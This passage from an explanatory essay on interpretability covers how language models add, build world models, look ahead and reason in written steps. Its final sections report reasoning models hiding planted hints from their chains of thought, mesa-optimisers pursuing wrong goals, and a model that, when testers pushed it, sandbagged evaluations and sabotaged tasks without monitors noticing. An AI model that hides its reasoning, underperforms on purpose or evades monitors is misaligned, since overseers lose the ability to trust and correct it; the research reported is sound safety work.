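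In Llama's MLPs, each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies them. For the hours task, in 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mainly on the starting hour and the other on the number of hours added. One neuron's first reading responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5, and its second responds when the number of hours added has a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The trigonometric identities for adding angles require products of two such readings, so these neurons may be part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. Feucht and colleagues do not show that the products follow the identities exactly.

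Two of the neurons deal only with whether the sum is odd or even. Removing them moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity. The rule machine could do without its parity rule, but neighbouring numbers lie close together on Llama's circles, so a rule that separates odd from even is useful.

### One neuron, two descriptions

The neuron that responds to hours divisible by five could be described as a rule of thumb or as part of an algorithm. It encodes a rule that favours sums one more than a multiple of 5 when the hour is a multiple of 5 and the number added is one more than a multiple of 5. It is also one of several neurons that together calculate an angle on the circle of period 5.

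The same is true of the neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' paper, which describes one addition neuron as a rule for answers with a 6 in the tens place. The ten numbers whose scores it raises most include 63, 163, 263, 363 and 963, and all ten end in 63 or 64. This pattern repeats every 100 numbers, as a wave of period 100 would.

Circles of period 2, 5 and 10 can together act as a last-digit rule. Suppose that each circle scores an answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and the right one, as in the clock algorithm. An answer with the right last digit then scores 3 in total, and no other answer scores more than 0.5. Adding the circles of period 20, 50 and 100 with equal weight separates answers that share a last digit. The right answer then scores at least 2.5 more than any wrong answer less than 100 away. An answer exactly 100 away scores the same as the right answer on all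 six circles, which may be why 114 sometimes appeared in place of 14.

Claude adds numbers by two routes, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. These could also correspond to a set of circles that represent numbers, with long periods tracking rough size and short periods tracking the last digit, although Anthropic's account does not describe them that way.

Some neurons fit only one of the descriptions. The neuron that raises 250 to 259 does not have 150 to 159 among its ten strongest answers, as it should if it followed a wave of period 100. A neuron in the first MLP of Llama 3 8B responds to numbers near 17 and near 170, which look similar when written but are far apart on the helix. Other neurons respond when the two numbers in a problem are equal, and in subtraction they raise the answer 0, which is the kind of special case one expects in a bag of heuristics. Nikankin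 and colleagues accept that models have Fourier features but consider them one part of a larger mixture.

The two accounts also focus on different stages. GPT-J builds the sum up to layer 18 and then converts it into an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the result appears at layer 18. Many of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues describe are in later layers, including the one for 150 to 180 in layer 24. Such neurons may convert an existing sum into scores for particular numbers. If so, the model first does a fairly compact calculation on circles, and a large collection of partial rules then helps to turn the result into an answer. The division is unlikely to be clean, because the studies used different versions of Llama 3 and Nikankin and colleagues also found rules about single operands in layers 16 and 17.

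Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find the circles in ordinary sums, then used the probes to change the sum that the model held while it answered calendar questions. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should produce June instead of July. On average, the answers moved to the intended month, which indicates that later layers use the circles. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and the method largely failed on some questions, such as "three months after January", so later layers probably use other information as well.

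It is reasonable to call the addition step in Llama 3.1 8B a noisy algorithm that works over a limited range of numbers. A single description in terms of circles and angles covers what the 28 neurons do, and it predicts their behaviour on tasks other than the one used to find them. The addition step doesn't meet the strict definition of an algorithm, however, because Llama gets some sums wrong.

### Experiments that could separate the accounts

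The accounts make different predictions about numbers outside the training range. If a model learned separate rules for separate ranges, it should fail on a range missing from its training examples. If it learned to add angles, it should still get the last digit right there, because the short circles repeat. A clean test would remove every sum in some range from a model's training text, leave the numbers themselves in other sentences, and then ask for the missing sums. The models in these studies had already been trained on ordinary text, where small numbers are common. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that numbers left out when they fitted the helix still fell in the right places on it, but the model had presumably seen those numbers in training, so this tests their formula, not the model's ability to generalise.

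Removing whole groups of neurons would also help distinguish rules of thumb from an algorithm. If the rules are independent, removing one should mainly harm the problems it covers. If a group of neurons calculates one angle, removing the group should damage nearly all problems and leave a particular kind of error. Without period 2, answers should have the wrong parity. Without periods 2, 5 and 10, they should be roughly the right size but have the wrong last digit. The parity experiment found the predicted error for one period. Keeping only the 28 neurons in layer 18 caused errors mostly when both numbers were large, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods.

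Nikankin and colleagues' ablations fit both accounts. A neuron whose activation follows a wave is also most active on some problems, so removing it would harm performance on those problems most. One could distinguish the accounts by comparing neurons with the same period but different preferred answers. If two such neurons are independent rules, removing one should barely affect the other's problems, but if they jointly calculate an angle, removing one should change that angle for both sets of problems.

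Of the predictions, researchers have tested reuse across tasks most directly. Rules that only work on prompts of the form "a+b=" would not help with months, so the transfers between sums and calendar questions are strong evidence against such rules. They are weaker evidence against a bag of heuristics in general, because a model could convert August to 8 and then use the same heuristics for many tasks. The periods of the neurons are better evidence on that point, since nothing about months would lead a model to learn a separate rule with period 10.

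Comparing addition with subtraction could take this further. A clock can subtract by turning backwards, so the same neurons could serve both operations with little change. Nikankin and colleagues compared the four arithmetic operations in pairs and found that, on average, only 54% of the neurons important to either operation were important to both. But that figure also covers multiplication and division, and includes late layers that only convert results into answers. A fairer test would look at the layers that build the sum and check whether the 28 neurons also handle questions like "four months before July", which Feucht and colleagues left for later work.

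All these experiments used models that store a number of up to three digits as one token. Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, splits numbers into single digits, so it also has to combine the digits of each number. Nikankin and colleagues warn that such models may add differently, as do Kantamneni and Tegmark.

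## Do networks model the world and plan ahead, or only appear to?

Llama can add 6 and 8 without keeping track of anything beyond the two numbers. But someone who follows a board game by hearing the moves has to remember where the pieces are, and a good player also has to consider possible future moves. A network could do both, or it could predict plausible moves from patterns in past games without representing the board or planning ahead.

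### A board inside the network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for a representation of the board inside a network trained to predict moves in Othello. Two players take turns to place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change discs several squares away. The researchers wrote each game as a list of the squares played and trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next square. The training data did not include the board, the colours or the rules.

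After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top-ranked move was illegal in 0.01% of positions from new games, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To rule out recall of whole games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened on the square C5, which removed about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of neurons got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer. The linear probes did badly because they were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white, while Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging either to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent.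 Linear probes trained on that distinction read the board almost perfectly.

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They repeated the change in each later layer, because those layers partly restored the original board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it, counting both missed legal moves and illegal ones.

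The same method worked on boards that no legal game could produce, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is stronger because the network can't have stored the legal moves for boards that never occurred in training.

### Many small rules for one board

The interventions show that later layers use a representation of the board, but not how earlier layers compute it. A transformer can't start from the opening position and update it after each move for a whole game, as a person would. Its representation of the board after move 20 is complete only in its later layers, and the early layers that process move 21 can't access the later layers' output. With eight layers, the network also has too few steps to chain 60 updates. It has to work out most of the board from the whole list of moves at once.

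In 2024, interpretability researchers traced how Othello-GPT computes the board state and concluded that it probably uses a bag of heuristics, although they couldn't rule out that it also has a compact algorithm. For example, one neuron in the second layer responds when a player has just taken A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. The neuron doesn't apply the same rule anywhere else on the board, and it sometimes marks these squares incorrectly, though later layers usually correct the error.

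The network seems to use similar fragments to get from the board to the legal moves. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detect, almost without error, certain lines of discs that make one particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three of the later layers detect about three quarters of them. When the researchers removed one of these neurons from the middle layers, the probability of its move fell by only about 1.5% on average, which suggests that other neurons support the same move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for such neurons with decision trees, which describe a neuron's activity through a series of yes-or-no questions.

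A network can compute a coherent board from fragmentary rules, just as the rule machine computes correct sums from its own, because a rule can sometimes be wrong if the others outweigh it. The board also simplifies the rest of the computation, since the network then needs only the 1,036 patterns to find the legal moves, however many games lead to the same position.

A large collection of local rules, each covering part of the board, may be close to the best that a transformer's design allows. A short program for Othello would check every square with the same instructions in a loop, but a transformer has no loops within a single pass, so it has to check all the squares side by side.

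### A map of Manhattan

A network's world model can also be good enough for ordinary questions and still have serious gaps. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that counting legal moves is a poor way to detect these gaps. They imagine Connect Four played on a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, even though it has no record of the board.

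"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two better tests, called compression and distinction. In the compression test, the model should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation. In the distinction test, two sequences lead to different situations, and the model should allow a continuation that is possible in only one of them after that sequence and not after the other.

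They applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and a third from random walks. A score of 1 is perfect on both tests. Distinction is the share of real differences that the model found.

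| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes, 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The legal-turn figures are rounded, and every model made some mistakes. Probes recovered the current intersection from the models' activations in more than 90% of cases, so by the usual standards all three models had a map.

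To create detours, the researchers replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one and let it continue. The shortest-route training examples averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly 68% of routes would have no detour. The model completed 69% of routes, which means it almost never recovered from a detour.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. The maps contained streets running in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real map of Manhattan. So the model's errors were not just random slips by a network with the right map.

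Training data made a large difference. Shortest routes include no examples of getting back from a wrong turn, whereas random walks cover every part of the map from many directions. There were also more random walks, 91 million against 2.9 million shortest routes. Variety probably mattered more than quantity, because the model with altered distances had 31 million examples and did no better overall than the one with 2.9 million.

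The same pattern held for two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well on both tests and kept playing legally after forced changes to its moves, while the version trained on championship games failed both tests and began making illegal moves immediately. These tests and Li and colleagues' altered boards both support the conclusion that a network trained on random Othello games has a coherent model of the board, at least for choosing legal moves.

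### Orbits without gravity

A network may have a model of the world without being able to use it for other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues compare Johannes Kepler, who described the shapes of planetary orbits, with Isaac Newton, whose laws explained the orbits and much else. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new systems.

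They then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The predictions were poor. The researchers ran the predictions for five groups of solar systems through a program that searches for a formula to fit the data, and it found a different formula for each group, such as cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When they gave a second model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions every time.

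Part of this failure may have been unavoidable. A planet's own mass, one of the three quantities in the law, barely affects its orbit, so a list of positions contains little information about it. But that doesn't explain why three of the five formulas ignored distance. Vafa and colleagues say that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each group. The formulas don't show that much, because the program returns a formula even when the predictions follow none. More likely, the network had nothing resembling a law of force.

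In a similar test on Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. Prior training on Othello did not help the transformer. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, against 0.71 for a transformer that started from random weights, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, against 0.84.

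The researchers found that networks tended to treat two boards alike when the same moves were legal on both. A network trained to write out the whole board often produced one with some discs wrong but the right set of legal moves. The test is demanding because the labels are random, so similar boards give no clue about each other's labels. Even so, networks that did better on these tests also did better at learning new tasks about the board, such as predicting which colour had more discs.

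The probes and interventions on Othello-GPT are compatible with this result. They show that the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. The later test shows that further training on a new task doesn't automatically build on the representation. An explanation that covers only the task a network was trained on may therefore be correct and still fail to predict what the network will learn next.

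The network trained on 20 billion tokens without learning a law of gravity, so better data alone may not be enough. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks to inductive biases for a remedy. These are the preferences for some solutions over others that a network gets from its design and training. Lemos and colleagues had earlier recovered Newton's law of gravity from a network trained on orbits, after building his laws of motion into its design.

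### Two skulls

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give the same output for every possible input. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and gives its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would be the parents of the next generation. The researchers trained the second by gradient descent to copy the first network's picture exactly.

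Because the only inputs are pixels, the researchers could also draw what every neuron computes as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right halves of these pictures matched from the early layers onwards, and separate neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the copy, the halves matched only in the final layer, and the earlier layers contained irregular patches.

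Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network altered the height of the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. Changing a weight in the copy distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation fractured, because it computes one idea in several separate places, and entangled, because changes to one thing affect others.

Looking at single neurons could miss features of the copy that are tidy but spread over several neurons, so the researchers also looked at combinations of neurons and changed the weights in random directions. The copy still produced meaningless distortions, while the Picbreeder network still produced meaningful changes.

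A more serious problem is that the two networks had to meet different demands. Picbreeder's visitors chose among pictures made by mutating earlier networks, so the process favoured networks whose weights could change without ruining the picture. Gradient descent optimised only the final image. The comparison proves that networks with identical behaviour can be organised very differently, but it is weaker evidence that gradient descent must produce the worse kind of organisation, a claim Kumar and colleagues don't make.

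Later work supports this more limited reading. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) finds that gradient descent can reach well-organised solutions, but only for a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with AI models that can interpret images. One of the resulting networks draws a skull. Small changes to its weights mostly produced other skulls, but the network's parts did not correspond neatly to eyes and mouths. It was better organised than one of the two original skull networks and less well organised than the other, so selection by people is not the only route to better organisation.

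It is much harder to show that language models are fractured. Kumar and colleagues' first example is GPT-3, from 2020, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-3 could have separate mechanisms for different objects, or a single adding mechanism that sometimes receives the wrong numbers. Kumar and colleagues accept that newer models rarely make such mistakes, but argue that the fracture could remain even when the answers are correct, as it does in the skull. Testing this would require looking inside the model or training it further. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses further training on Picbreeder networks, and argues that well-organised networks are better at keeping old skills when they learn new ones.

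### Search, learned optimisers and reflexes

A network that represents the current state of a game may still choose its moves by reflex, going directly from features of the position to a move. An example is the rule "move the knight to where it attacks two pieces at once". Looking ahead means representing a later state or move and using it to make the current choice. Search also requires comparing several possibilities, so a network can look ahead along a single line of play without searching.

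In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues describe a safety concern about networks that search. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, since it searches for weights that reduce the loss. If it produces a network that is also an optimiser, they call that network a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. They worry that the network's internal objective could differ from the one developers used in training, which would lead it to competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations.

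Finding a future move in a network's activations with a probe is weak evidence that the network looks ahead, because the best later move often follows from the present position. The evidence is much stronger if changing the represented future move changes the present choice as predicted. Even then, the network could have stored the whole sequence as one pattern, as a chess player can recognise a standard checkmate without working through it. Signs of calculation would include separate parts that compute what follows from a move, alternatives that are evaluated and rejected, and better answers when the network has more time.

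### Future moves in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network in Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine built on a neural network, looks ahead. Leela normally combines its network with a conventional search program, but the researchers used the network alone. It chooses a move after one pass and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

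They selected 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, the square of that third move, h4, should affect its choice of the first. They made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker version. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced its activations with those from the changed board, one square and layer at a time.

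Patching the third move's square at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, a drop that would cut a 50% probability to 13%. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that Leela plays the move and the chance that it doesn't. Excluding the changed square and the squares of the first and third moves, the most important of the other 61 squares in each puzzle had an effect of only 0.55 on average.

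One attention head in layer 12 often copied information from the third move's square to the first move's. When the researchers set just that one attention value to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In another experiment, they blocked heads that follow the movement of particular pieces, such as rooks, from carrying information away from the third move's square, so that Leela couldn't work out what the piece would do there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, and blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe could also predict the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

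The piece-movement result is the hardest to explain as memorised patterns, because those heads help work out the consequences of a piece being on a square it hasn't reached yet. Memorisation could still explain some of the other effects. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of all the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles, so Leela may have parts that specialise in sacrifices. Leela also learned by imitating an earlier version's search results, which would reward it for recognising the outcome of a search without carrying one out.

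Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't test whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela considers more than one sequence of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

Leela can also look ahead and then play something else. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' experiments on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and argues that learned preferences for certain moves override the look-ahead on these puzzles. Something similar happened in the language models that handled logical form correctly but answered according to their judgment of the content. A wrong move is therefore poor evidence that a network can't look ahead.

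### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible, and planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in planner or a model of the game's rules.

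Researchers used probes to find where the agent represented its future moves, watched those plans form, and then changed them. The agent followed the altered plans, so the plans guide what it does. They appeared during training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computing time before acting. That benefit is good evidence against a reflex, which would give the same answer however long the agent waited. The plans seemed to grow from the boxes and the targets at the same time, much like the standard method of searching for a route from both ends.

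A sceptic could reply that each step of this process is a rule of thumb, such as "if a box should move right from here, it should probably keep moving right". Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues described such rules in a similar Sokoban network in 2025. They found that the network's weights extend paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, one square at a time, and that the strength of the activations determines which of several competing paths survives.

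Even if the sceptic's description is accurate, the evidence still supports search. The network runs the same weights repeatedly, so a simple local rule can build a long path, much as column addition handles long numbers by repeating one step. Its search is less orderly than a textbook program's, because it handles each box separately instead of representing the whole warehouse at each step. Whether the agent is a learned optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense depends on whether the activation strengths that rank its paths count as an objective. These strengths are spread over the network, and no one could read a goal from them.

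### Choosing a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chose the rhyme for the second line of a couplet before writing that line. They had expected it to improvise until the end of the line and then pick any word that rhymed, which is possible for a model that writes one token at a time. In their main example, the first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, which ended with "rabbit".

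When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a line that ended with "habit" instead. When they also inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended with "green", which doesn't rhyme. Across 25 poems, such changes altered the last word as intended in about 70% of cases, and only when made at the line break.

The best evidence that Claude writes towards a goal is that the words in the middle of the line changed to lead up to the new ending. The candidate rhymes may well arise by association, in which the end of the first line makes rhyming words more likely and the model later uses whichever is strongest. But an association with the last word alone would have left the middle of the line unchanged.

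Nobody has traced how Claude chooses between "rabbit" and "habit", so the experiment doesn't show search. Claude may evaluate how well each word would fit the poem, or it may simply choose the more common one. Researchers could test this by changing the first line so that "rabbit" still rhymes but makes less sense. If Claude evaluates its candidates, the "rabbit" feature should weaken at the line break, before Claude writes the second line.

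## What changes when a model reasons in written steps?

Claude chooses a rhyme before it writes the line, so only an experiment on its activations can reveal the choice. Reasoning models also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

Writing out its reasoning changes what a model can compute. In a single pass, a transformer can take only as many steps as its layers allow, but each token of a chain of thought takes another pass, which can use the tokens produced by earlier passes. A model that writes 4,000 tokens before its answer can therefore carry out a much longer sequence of simple operations than it could in one pass.

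### Two procedures made of simple steps

Suppose a model has learned no arithmetic except a table with 200 entries. Each entry maps two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 to the last digit of their sum and the new carry. To add 7,486 and 2,539, the model writes one line for each column, starting from the right.

| Column | Entry the model looks up | Digit it writes | Carry it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
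| Units | 6, 9, carry 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 8, 3, carry 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4, 5, carry 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 7, 2, carry 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last carry becomes the leading digit, so the answer is 10,025. Every step is a lookup, but together the steps perform column addition, which works for numbers of any length. Apart from the 200 entries, the model needs only a rule for finding its place, such as "read the column to the left of the last one". A table that gave the answer in one step would need 100 million entries for numbers of up to four digits.

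Heuristics can also form an algorithm if the model checks their results. To find the whole number whose square is 1,849, a model might recall that 40² is 1,600 and 50² is 2,500, and guess 45. The square of 45 is 2,025, which is too large, so it tries 42, whose square is 1,764, and then 43, which is right. The guesses can come from a crude heuristic because each wrong one narrows the range, so the model must eventually reach the answer. This process is a search, and the written steps include the rejected candidates.

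Long chains also create more chances to go wrong. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will get through a hundred steps without an error only about 37% of the time.

The best description of such a model depends on how much of its work the explanation covers. A researcher who studies one neuron might find that it responds to an 8, a 3 and a carry. A researcher who studies one pass would correctly report a lookup, and only someone who studies the whole text would find an algorithm. A model can therefore use the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described within single passes and still run an algorithm across many passes. The text is also an incomplete record of the computation, because attention heads can retrieve activations from earlier positions as well as the words there.

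### What written steps make possible

Written steps make even very simple models more powerful. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) studied linear predictors, which multiply the input tokens by weights, add up the results and choose the token with the highest score. Such a predictor can't tell whether exactly one of two bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, is 1. It answers 1 when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The answer for two 0s should be 0, so *b* must be negative. The answer for a single 1 should be 1, so *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* must both be at least 0. Then *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is positive, so the predictor wrongly answers 1 when both bits are 1.

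The predictor can compute the XOR of the two bits if it writes one intermediate token first. This token, *z*, is 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.5 is at least 0, meaning that both bits are 1. The predictor then answers 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*z* − 0.5 is at least 0. Both expressions are linear, but converting the first into a definite 0 or 1 is a nonlinear step, which lets the predictor compute XOR when a single linear rule cannot.

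Malach proves a general version of this result. A large enough network of such threshold rules can calculate anything that a computer can, and the predictor can write the output of one rule at each step. So a linear predictor can learn to approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, given suitable training texts.

The theorem requires training texts that contain the intermediate steps of the calculation, and the length of these texts can grow as a power of the calculation's running time. The proof covers only texts made of 0s and 1s and a predictor that always writes its top-scoring token. The predictor also has separate weights for every position in the text, so a predictor trained on inputs of one length has no rules for longer inputs. This makes it more like a long list of rules than a short algorithm. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so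 it can reuse one rule throughout a text. The theorem shows what a next-token predictor can learn from ideal training texts, but not what language models learn from ordinary ones.

*Position* (2025) restates the theorem and conjectures that chains of thought exploit structure in which a problem splits into pieces that each depend on only a few inputs. Each column of a sum, for example, depends only on two digits and a carry.

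Malach also found a trade-off between the number of steps and the difficulty of learning each one. The parity of 64 bits is whether the number of 1s among them is odd. A rule that combines two bits at a time needs 63 steps to compute it, while one that combines eight at a time needs nine. But a learner that doesn't know which bits to combine first must choose among 2,016 pairs for the first rule and 4.4 billion groups of eight for the second. A model that has learned larger steps can write a shorter chain of thought, so readers can see less of the calculation.

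To test the idea, Malach trained a simple network without attention heads on worked examples of multiplying two four-digit numbers. It got 96.9% of 1,000 unseen problems exactly right, matching a transformer with seven billion weights that other researchers had trained for arithmetic. Malach's format treated each pair of digits to multiply, such as 3 × 5, as a single token, so the network could look up the product. A small transformer trained on the same format got only 72% of the digits right, so good worked examples don't guarantee success.

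### Which sentences decide the answer

In a real chain of thought, some sentences matter much more than others. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the important ones in the output of a reasoning model with 14 billion weights. They chose ten mathematics questions that the model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect attempt at each. The attempts averaged 144 sentences.

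A simple way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model before and after the sentence, make it answer at once, and compare the answers. Calculations matter most by this measure, but it misses sentences that matter because of what the model goes on to do. Bogdan and colleagues therefore also let the model finish its reasoning 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from the point just before it. From the second set, they used only the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. They compared the distributions of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. By this second measure, sentences that set out a plan or questioned an earlier step mattered more than calculations and recalled facts.

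One question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three digits, while the other four 6s take four each. The model at first reasoned towards 20 by counting four binary digits for every base-16 digit. In sentence 13, it began to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. It worked out that the number is 419,430, which takes 19 binary digits, noticed the conflict with 20, rechecked its arithmetic and found the cause of its mistake. Forcing an answer immediately after sentence 13 would not have revealed the sentence's importance, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

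A calculation can therefore be necessary and still score low. Once the model has decided to convert the number, it will almost certainly do the arithmetic, so replacing one arithmetic sentence rarely changes the result. Similarly, the decision to add column by column determines every digit that follows. Resampling finds the steps where the reasoning could have gone another way, which are only some of the steps the answer depends on.

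Bogdan and colleagues also found that some attention heads inside the model concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. In another experiment, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the predictions in each later sentence changed. The results of both methods correlated only weakly with those of resampling, averaging 0.22 and 0.20. Both methods have limitations, since a sentence's position affects how much attention it receives, and blocking attention creates a situation that did not occur in training. The resampling results are more convincing, but they come from 20 attempts at questions that the model could easily get right or wrong, where a single sentence is most likely to change the outcome.

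### What a chain of thought leaves out

Claude claimed to have carried the 1 only after it had given the sum, so that explanation couldn't have affected the result. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, but may still omit other decisive influences.

Researchers rarely know a model's full internal process, so they can't compare it with the chain of thought. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) uses a narrower test, following earlier work by Turpin and colleagues. The researchers add a cue to the prompt that influences the model's behaviour, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, and check whether the written reasoning describes that influence.

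Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites acknowledgement rates from earlier tests as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young then tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time, and hints that invited them to agree with someone 53.9% of the time.

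Young calls this rate faithfulness, but it differs from the faithfulness of a circuit, which compares a simplified network with the original. The rate covers only the influence that the researcher planted, so a model that acknowledged every hint could still leave out other influences. Some answers may also have changed by chance, since a model can answer differently on a second attempt without any hint, and in those cases there was no influence to acknowledge. Still, the rate varies widely between models, which shows that low disclosure isn't inevitable.

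Developers also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, often using a second model as the monitor. Monitorability is how well a monitor can catch misbehaviour this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports lower monitorability than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports lower scores at most lengths of output.

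These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that evasion may mostly be a risk on tasks that need little reasoning. This fits how models compute, since a model has to write out a calculation that is too long for its layers to do in a single pass, but can do a short one without writing it down. If so, monitors will miss more as models learn to do more in each pass.

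A change in design could have the same effect. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, so the number of layers no longer limits how many steps the model can take before it writes a token. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

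### Internal states that a model can put into words

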